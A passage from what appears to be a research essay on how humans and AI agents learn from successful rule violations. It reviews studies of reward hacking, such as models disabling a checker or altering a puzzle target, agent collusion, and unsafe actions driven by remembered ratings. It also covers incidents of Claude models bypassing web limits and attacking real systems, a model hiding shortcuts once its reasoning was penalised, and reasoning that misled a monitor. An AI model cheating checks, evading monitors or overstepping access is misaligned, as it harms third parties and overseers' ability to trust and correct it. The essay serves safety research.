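Organisations also vary in how well they learn from close calls. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes research in which large US airlines learned from theirs. The researchers warned that airlines may interpret an averted collision as proof that their safety systems are good enough. An averted collision may well show that a warning system works, but the two aircraft still came close enough to need it. According to the engineering magazine Design World,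 a study of NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognising near-misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

### Rare losses and personal experience

People who learn about a rare loss from their own results tend to give it less weight than people who read its probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues mention backing up a hard drive as an everyday decision made from experience. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options for real money. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Before choosing, the others could press a button for each option as often as they liked to sample its payoffs.

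One of the six problems closely resembles the backup rule. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, because the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling. Each group had just 25 students, but across all six problems the gap averaged 36 percentage points and was always in the direction the researchers had predicted.

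Small samples explain much of the difference. The median student sampled only 15 times per problem across the two buttons. Twelve of the 25 students who faced the problem with the loss of 32 saw that loss less often than expected from its true probability, and all 12 chose the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13.

The students also seem to have relied more on recent results. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. This matters because more data would correct a sampling error but would not help someone who mostly ignores older data. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that other researchers attributed the whole gap to sampling error, but argue that sampling error explains only part of it.

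Giving recent results more weight can mislead a learner even when it has complete information. Suppose a simple learner watches every restart with a backup in place and works out how much time skipping the backup would have gained or lost. It keeps an average in which each new result counts for 10% and the old average for 90%. If the average is a gain of 10 minutes, one failed restart turns it into a loss of 490. After 38 clean restarts, it is positive again. If one restart in 100 fails, skipping the backup loses 40 minutes on average, but this learner will favour skipping about two-thirds of the time, however long it watches.

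### Why people keep rules that are profitable to break

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 participants and found that many people follow a rule even when breaking it would earn them more money. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. They were told that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also that moving as fast as possible would earn the most. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

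Even so, 70% of participants waited. The share was 58% among those who first had to answer questions about the payoffs, to check that they understood what waiting would cost. When Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the rule depending on how many others did, about 20% said they would always follow it and 34% said they would always break it. Many of the rest would follow it only if enough other people did.

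Some participants did the task alone three times. Among the 239 who had answered the questions about payoffs, about 50% followed the rule the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third. So at least a quarter of those who profited from breaking the rule in the first round followed it in the second. A learner that simply repeated what paid best would have become less likely to follow the rule. Participants learned nothing new from the profit, since the instructions had already explained it, but that doesn't explain why compliance rose.

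Other people's violations had a clearer effect. Some participants could see the moves of up to six earlier participants. When they saw at least two people and just one broke the rule, compliance fell by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. When they saw all six break it, compliance fell to 55%. Seeing everyone obey made no significant difference. In a later round that participants completed alone, those who had seen only violations were still about 12 points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none.

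These participants had learned how others behave, but nothing about whether the rule served a purpose. In a further test with 490 people, seeing violations made breaking the rule seem less inappropriate, but did not make following it seem any less appropriate. This resembles what Vaughan describes, but on a small scale in a laboratory and over minutes instead of years. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it.

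Adding a reason for the rule raised compliance only slightly, from 55% to 61%, when breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. A 10% chance of losing all the money in the task added almost nothing to that, while a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%.

### When a violation exposes a bad rule

People who break a rule are sometimes right about it. For years, US airlines told passengers to switch off electronic devices during take-off and landing, in case radio signals interfered with the aircraft's instruments. Many passengers forgot or didn't bother, and their flights landed safely. In 2013 the FAA let airlines drop most of the restriction after an expert committee concluded that most airliners could tolerate the signals.

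The passengers' experience was weak evidence for this change, because passengers can't see whether a cockpit instrument has given a false reading. Ordinary flights also couldn't show whether devices were safe in the rare conditions that mattered most. The FAA warned that crews might still ask passengers to switch off their devices on about 1% of flights, when visibility was poor and the landing system might not tolerate interference.

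Violations can also show that a sound rule has a bad procedure. Some hospitals require nurses to scan the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving a drug, so that a computer can check that they have the right patient. If a wristband is smudged or hard to reach, a nurse may scan a spare copy of the barcode instead. The patient will usually get the right drug anyway, which is little reason to drop the check. But if nurses use spare barcodes every day, that is good evidence that the hospital needs better wristbands.

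The hospital can act on a near-miss only if it hears about it. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, a study of near-misses in radiation treatment for cancer, Jung (2021) describes psychological safety as an important influence on whether staff report incidents. Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can speak up without suffering for it. Suppose 50 server restarts a year hang and then recover, and agents report half of them if reporting is safe but only a tenth if each report brings a penalty. With the penalty, the operator's log will show 5 hangs instead of 25, and she may conclude that the servers have become five times as reliable.

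A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US aviation. *Airline Close Calls*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a newspaper's finding that near-misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people more willing to report.

Dillon and Tinsley, however, think that organisations miss a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near-misses. US aviation has a partial answer to this conflict. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, but not for one who broke the rule on purpose. That encourages pilots to report mistakes without rewarding deliberate risks. This waiver would not cover the maintenance agent's 20 skipped backups, so the agent would have little reason to report them.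 An operator who wants to hear about deliberate exceptions needs to treat the report separately from the breach, for instance by penalising a concealed exception much more heavily than a reported one.

### Which of these mistakes require human motives?

NASA's managers were under schedule and budget pressure, and a learner without such pressure might have been slower to accept eroded O-rings. But any learner, even without that pressure, can miss a rare loss in a small sample, give too much weight to recent results or rely on a record from before it cut its safety margins. Any reviewer can also be misled if all its information comes from the agent it is reviewing.

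The traffic-light experiments suggest that human motives can also lead people to follow a rule. More than half of the participants gave up money to follow a rule that had no stated purpose, and many expected others to disapprove if they broke it. A learner that only maximised its payoff would have crossed on red every time. It wouldn't feel shame or pressure to fit in, but it could still copy others' violations if it learned from records of what had worked for them. It could also learn to hide near-misses, even without fear of punishment, if reporting them lowered its score.

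## What do AI agents do after violations that went well?

A language model can learn from its successes in two ways. Its designers can record what it did and how well that went, then include the record in its prompt (the text it reads before the next task), which leaves the model itself unchanged. Or they can use the results to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This changes the model's tendencies but doesn't give it a record to consult.

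If an agent breaks a rule more often after a violation that went well, it may have revised its view of the rule, as the Bayesian maintenance agent does after enough clean restarts. It may instead have revised its view of itself, like the smoker who takes a lapse as a sign of a weak will. Or the reward may only have reinforced the act, so the agent repeats it without having concluded anything. These explanations predict different behaviour, so researchers can compare them without settling whether language models have beliefs.

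| Explanation | Where further breaches should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Revised view of the rule | Wherever the same reason against the rule applies | Evidence that the rule is sound |
| Revised view of itself | Under unrelated rules too | Learning that the first breach was allowed |
| Mere reinforcement | In situations that resemble the rewarded one | Removing or reversing the reward |

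### A habit lost on easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents maths problems and a coding tool that could help solve them. Agents lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool loses an extra 0.5 units, so it gives a better result on average only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem (0.5 / 5) or about 42 points on a simple one (0.5 / 1.2).

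The researchers started with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and trained two more versions of it to use the tool. One learned from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO). The other learned by trial and error (GRPO), earning one point for a correct answer and half a point for using the tool. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Over five rounds, each agent worked through simple problems, which it could usually solve without the tool, and then hard ones. Its past actions and rewards stayed in its prompt, and its weights did not change.

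| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after | Change in payoff per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% | −0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% | −0.29 |

The last column is calculated from the experiment's reward values. The GRPO version's tool use on hard problems fell by 40.1 percentage points, which saved it 0.20 units per problem on average (0.401 × 0.5), but its accuracy fell by 14 points, which lost it 0.70 (0.14 × 5). Han and colleagues describe this kind of drift as self-interested, but all four agents earned less of the reward they were supposedly pursuing.

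An agent with a good reason to revise its view of the tool would have done so only for simple problems. Success without the tool on easy arithmetic is weak evidence about hard algebra, just as routine restarts that went well without a backup are weak evidence about restarts after a hardware change. GPT-4.1-mini could clearly tell the two kinds of problem apart, yet its tool use still fell on the hard ones. The agents may have drawn a bad inference from their record, or they may just have continued the pattern in their prompt, a long series of problems solved without a tool. Giving them the same history with the rewards deleted would help distinguish these explanations.

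It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from skipping the tool. In the first round, the DPO version's accuracy fell by 9.5 points while its tool use hardly changed. Han and colleagues suggest that a long run of overly simple tasks also encourages shallow reasoning. Every percentage in their results matches a whole number of problems out of 157, which suggests that the test had 157 hard problems. If so, the untrained model's loss of accuracy amounts to seven problems.

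The experiment only loosely resembles real rule-breaking. The models were small, and the researchers set the rewards so that skipping the tool would earn more on simple problems. Using the tool was also an optional habit that training had strengthened, with no stated reason and no author to ask, so the models might have followed an explicit prohibition more reliably.

### When a breach needs company

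In a second experiment, eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, while those who stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the results. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, and Han and colleagues again trained versions of the model, this time to avoid colluding.

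When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the untrained model started with a collusion rate of 76.8%. Training lowered this starting rate to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. But the rates rose over the three rounds when collusion needed two or four agents, because early attempts tended to succeed. When it needed six or eight, early attempts tended to fail, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

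The payoffs explain much of this. At a threshold of four, an agent that colludes needs at least three of the other seven to join it. It gains on average if the chance of that is above 50%. If each of the others colludes independently at the GRPO version's rate of 35.7%, the chance is 48%. Training had left these agents just below the break-even point, so one lucky round could push them past it. At a threshold of six, the same rate gives a colluder only a 6% chance of success.

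Han and colleagues trace one run of the GRPO version in which five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some that held back at first had reasoned that they lacked information and that staying out was safest. In the second round, two of these looked at the previous result, and their reasoning now included the thought "maybe others are thinking the same". Their view of the other agents had changed, but they may never have had a view about whether collusion was wrong, since they had abstained out of caution about their payoffs. The profit from colluding, like a cartel's profit, was not evidence about whether it was wrong.

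A third experiment was more encouraging, because it showed that rewarded violations don't always weaken an agent's training, even in a small model. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. An agent scored well when the number moved the way it had proposed, so an agent in the minority could often do better by abandoning its role and siding with the majority. The untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned their roles more often as the rounds went on. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on its role with DPO rarely abandoned it in any round.

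### Memories of good ratings

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how agents use memories of actions that pleased customers. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of the agent's past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models they tested did anything unsafe. With it, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. They repeated actions that had scored well, even though those actions now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant offered reassurance and deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

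The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably be pleased whether or not the company's refund policy is sound, so the rating's likelihood ratio on the policy was close to 1. The agent gave it far more weight than that. (With only ten test requests at each point, one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by 10 points, so the exact moment of the collapse means little.)

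Shao and colleagues then told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide for themselves. On average, this lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction added no evidence about any rule and left the record of rewards unchanged. An agent that had weighed the evidence and concluded that a rule was mistaken would have had little reason to change its behaviour. So in at least some of these cases, the agents had been following the record without weighing it. Several explanations could account for the cases where the instruction didn't help.

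A fall in compliance after a successful violation may also have nothing to do with the violation. Shao and colleagues had a much larger coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes were about ordinary software repairs, so they gave the agent no evidence against the rule on harmful code. A record of successful work seems to have been enough to make it less compliant. An experiment on successful violations therefore needs a comparison group of agents whose remembered successes broke no rule.

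### When success changes the weights

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is often hard to measure because someone has to work out whether each high score was deserved.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty with a simple puzzle. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and a short program checked its answer. The model could also alter the puzzle or the program. Its reward depended mainly on passing the check, but the researchers separately recorded whether it had really solved the puzzle.

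Only two of the eight models that went straight into this training learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. Several models that had been honest then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated. The models that learned to cheat also got worse at solving the puzzle honestly.

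A simple learner shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose it has no opinion about the check, and its attempts in each round of training have the same mix of honest work and cheating as the attempts that passed in the round before. If every cheat passes and half of the honest attempts do, the odds of cheating double each round. A learner that starts with one cheat in 100 attempts will be cheating more than half the time after seven rounds, but one that starts with none will never cheat.

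The way the models cheated also fits reinforcement, because each relied on one method that had been rewarded. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. If these models had concluded that passing honestly didn't matter, each could have used both methods.

The models then cheated on HumanEval too, a standard set of programming problems they had not trained on. They wrote code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Reinforcement can also explain this, since the new problems closely resembled the old ones.

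Khalifa and colleagues' results support only the claim that cheating carries over from one coding task to another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a much wider spread, from reward hacking in training to other kinds of misconduct. The wider finding matters more for the three explanations, because a model that gets away with cheating on a test learns nothing about whether other rules are sound. A revised view of the test therefore can't explain why the model would go on to break those rules.

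A model that has cheated thousands of times may start to misbehave in other ways because it has come to see itself as the kind of agent that cheats. Or the rewards may have strengthened something that many kinds of misconduct share, such as a readiness to disregard instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to keep the reward the same while changing what the act means. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model that the hack is allowed during training. If the misconduct then spreads less, the reward alone can't explain the spread.

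Ordinary success can also have side effects. Shao and colleagues found that models that trained themselves on coding problems they had written became steadily less safe over 200 steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

### Limits on real websites

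Outside designed experiments, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things that the company's Claude models did during tests and everyday work at the company:

- They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have.
- They got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
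- They got round limits in the tool that they use to fetch web pages.

In the last two, Claude worked around a limit instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

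Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. A grader that checked only whether the form went through would have counted this as a success, because it would have missed the harm to other people.

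Incidents like these don't show whether earlier successes caused the behaviour, because two possible causes look the same from the outside. Training may have rewarded Claude for getting past obstacles, including some that were really rules. Or Claude may have judged that a particular limit wasn't meant for its case, as an agent might when it finds the shared database idle.

### Changing the evidence

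One way to tell them apart is to change the evidence the model sees and check whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in September 2026 for more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The same method would suit a test of what models do after a successful breach, though these incidents were not such a test.

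In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used a leaked login to get into a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from various points in the record. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it acted in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

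Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its conduct depended partly on what it thought the rules allowed. Mythos 5 responded much less to facts that should have mattered, which is closer to what reinforcement would produce.

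A model's written reasons are weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs without the preceding context. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5's explanation also misled an automated monitor, which read its reasoning and accepted that nothing real was at stake. The colluding agents that cited the previous round's result may also have acted for reasons other than the ones they wrote down.

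Anthropic also checked whether training had rewarded biased reasoning. It found examples of it in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. This is evidence that rewards did not directly teach the models to reason this way, though they may have reinforced the persistence that the reasoning served to justify.

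## How could an agent be trained to weigh its successes properly?

Suppose the maintenance agent has skipped one backup and the restart went well. Ideally, it would take a backup before the next restart anyway. It would lower its belief in the rule's rationale from 90% to about 89.9% and tell the operator what it had done. If it had stronger evidence, such as ten clean restarts under full traffic, it would also show her that evidence and suggest changing the traffic rule.

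Training has to teach an agent to act, update its beliefs and report correctly, and an agent can learn one of these without the others. An agent that obeys the rules but never reports evidence against them leaves bad rules in place. If it judges the evidence well but acts on its own conclusions, it is changing the rules without authorisation.

### Why reward teaches something else

Reinforcement learning strengthens acts that score above average. The size of the change depends on the score, which doesn't reflect what the success showed about the rule. A breach that saves 10 minutes gets the same reinforcement whether or not it really tested the rule.

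Some training methods also shrink the effect of a rare, large loss. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt a task several times, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent handles ten restarts and skips the backup in five. If nothing fails, each skip scores 10 and each backup 0, which GRPO rescales to +1 and −1. If one skip fails and loses 5,000 minutes, its rescaled score is −3.0, and the other four skips get about +0.34 each. The total for skipping is then about −1.7, compared with +5 in a group without a failure. If one skip in 100 fails, about 95 groups in 100 have no failure. Training therefore pushes the agent towards skipping, although each skip loses 40 minutes on average.

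Designers can add a monitor that penalises the breaches it detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates. If a breach gains 10 points and the monitor catches one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 200 points before obeying scores higher on average. More training can make the model less safe, because if the model gets better at hiding breaches and the monitor catches only one in 100, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 points.

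When breaches pay on average, Baum argues, reward favours treating a safety rule as an obstacle to get round instead of as useful evidence about what its author intended. Separate safety training may not fix this, because a model that can recognise such training may learn to respect the rules only there. The analysis identifies what reward favours, which isn't always what a given model learns. (Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated in the number puzzle, even after seeing examples.)

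### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the breaches that designers can detect. In that puzzle, a model could cheat only by altering a file, so a program could catch every cheat by comparing the files before and after. Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 point for an honest solution, nothing for a failed attempt, and between 0.25 and 0.75 for a detected cheat. The most susceptible model's cheating rate fell below 20%, and its honest performance kept improving. Among its solutions to the HumanEval programming problems that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated also fell, from 38% to 15%. Even with the heaviest penalty, a cheat scored more on average than an honest attempt with less than a 25% chance of success, so a larger penalty might have worked better.

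Adding a stern prohibition to the prompt during training worked much less well. Cheating fell, but with the strictest wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Removing the cheats from the worked examples before training began worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

Designers often know that a reward is unreliable but can't repair it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling the model how unreliable its reward was. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with one. If those values were evenly spread, agreeing earned as much on average as correcting. But each prompt included a label showing how easily that evaluator could be swayed. After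 training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction, and the task was far simpler than an agent's real work. Still, of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching a likelihood ratio, because the model learns that the same reward can mean different things. The maintenance agent, for example, might be told in a label that its score leaves out losses on other people's machines.

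### Changing what a rewarded breach means

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the reward. Suppose a training exercise mistakenly rewards an agent for skipping backups. The designers add a line to the prompt saying that backups are unnecessary in this exercise. The agent still gets the reward for skipping them, but it is now following instructions, so it no longer learns that breaking rules is rewarded. The designers remove the line for real work, where the rule applies as usual.

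Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the effect with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when that line was left out, though still often in capitals.

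They then turned to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, makes it misbehave much more widely. A line describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code. A line saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched line that did not mention errors had no such effect.

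Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. For example, when training reinforces one of a simple learner's two options, the push towards that option is proportional to one minus its current probability. If the prompt has raised that probability from 1% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

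This would also explain a result in a separate paper with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that best drew out a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, only on programs that cheated by working for a single test case. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less than one trained without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the programming language C#, were much less effective.

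Inoculation is fragile. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that it weakens with longer training. Designers have to know in advance which behaviour to describe. Inoculation can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still gave misaligned answers under some other standing instructions, including a benign one.

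Both 2025 papers trained models to copy examples, so they don't show whether inoculation works when a model discovers a rule violation itself and is rewarded for it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a model could usually pass only by cheating. Models trained without inoculation learned to cheat and became more misaligned in other settings. Inoculated models also learned to cheat, but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated.

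Both groups had earned rewards for cheating, so what the act meant in context seems to have mattered too, which is consistent with a model's view of itself playing a role. The result may not hold for every model, because an earlier replication by the UK AI Security Institute, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

### When the model only professes the belief

Designers can't add a line to every prompt an agent will ever learn from, so it would be more convenient to teach the agent in advance how to interpret its rewards. Jose and Stastny tried this too, training the same model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this, since it described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating.

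The model that had read the documents then went through the same rewarded training and ended up more misaligned than models that hadn't read them. Its misalignment scores, which average ten measures of misconduct, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs. Models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs. An inoculation prompt still worked on the model, although one of the wordings had become unreliable.

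Documents did shape later learning when they taught a new connection. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge acts by their consequences began to reason that way about ethical questions when it later learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add such a link more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and bad character that models probably learn from ordinary text. They tested one model in one environment, with far less text than a developer might use.

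The maintenance agent might correctly explain that a lucky restart is little evidence about a rule, and still learn from its next lucky restart that skipping backups works. The operator therefore can't find out how the agent learns from its successes just by asking it.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, though they were addressing a different problem. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where this served its goal. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, but its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

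Next, they generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. To get the best of these explanations, they gave the model that wrote them instructions that they removed before training. One instruction was to argue openly for changing a rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. An agent with evidence against a rule should do something similar.

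In a third set of examples, which was less like the test, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, working as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with explanations. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate was 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

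A developer could write similar advice about successful violations. For example, a user might say that she has skipped 20 backups without trouble and wants to stop making them, and the assistant would explain what those 20 cases can and can't show. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this kind of example. They also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it, and an agent that is rewarded for its violations is in that situation.

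Such training may also not carry over well to new situations. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. According to Jose and Stastny, OpenAI researchers found that the benefits of training on alignment documents often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The advice examples did improve an audit, which makes them more promising, but this doesn't show that they would prepare an agent for thousands of rewarded breaches.

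### What written policies ask for

Training on reasons requires someone to write the reasons down. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mostly on judgement and explains the thinking behind its guidance. It also sets a few firm limits that Claude may not weigh against other considerations, such as never helping to create biological weapons. Claude should stay within these limits even when it encounters a persuasive argument for crossing one, including an argument of its own, though it may admit that the argument is interesting.

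As with temptation, most of the convincing arguments for crossing a firm limit may be false alarms. If crossing the limit is justified in one situation in a million, but manipulation or bad reasoning produces an equally convincing argument in one in a thousand, only about one in 1,000 such arguments is right. A run of successful breaches is also an argument for crossing a limit, so an agent should treat it with the same suspicion.

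The backup rule is not a limit of that kind, so the constitution's standard is care rather than absolute refusal. Claude should be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply to its case, and should report that it can't finish a task rather than bypass a safeguard. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on authority. It ranks instructions by who issued them, so a user can change some defaults but can't override the rules that OpenAI places at the top. The Model Spec is therefore clearer about who can amend a rule, while the constitution covers in more detail how an agent might talk itself into an exception. Neither document can ensure that training rewards the behavior it describes.

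### Keeping reports honest

When an agent admits that it skipped a backup, its operator will be tempted to penalise the admission. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did something similar by applying a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model.

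Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader did not have access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

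OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that penalising bad reasoning can produce more capable and better-aligned agents when training is light. But under heavier training, according to Khalifa and colleagues' summary of that work, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating at a high rate.

A designer who wants honest reports should therefore look for breaches in the agent's actions, for instance by checking whether a backup exists, and avoid scoring its written reasoning. Some breaches of other rules will not show up in the backup log, and the agent's own words may be the only evidence of them, so penalising those words would be especially harmful.

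### What to remember and what to reward

Designers can also change what the agent keeps in memory and when it is rewarded. None of the experiments above tests the following designs directly, so the last column gives only the nearest evidence.

| Design | What it could correct | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Store the conditions, the reason and any near-miss with each result | Treating an easy success as a test of the rule | Agents behaved more safely when told that their memories were for reference only |
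| Give credit for reporting a breach | Concealment | US aviation waives some penalties for pilots who report mistakes |
| Delay the reward until harm would have appeared | Mistaking hidden harm for success | None here |
| Reward the group's result | Gains made at other agents' expense | None here |

Besides the 10 minutes saved, a useful memory of a skipped backup would record that the restart was routine, that it hung for a while before recovering, and that a colleague's data might still turn out to be missing. An agent with this record could work out how much the success proved, though it might not use the facts.

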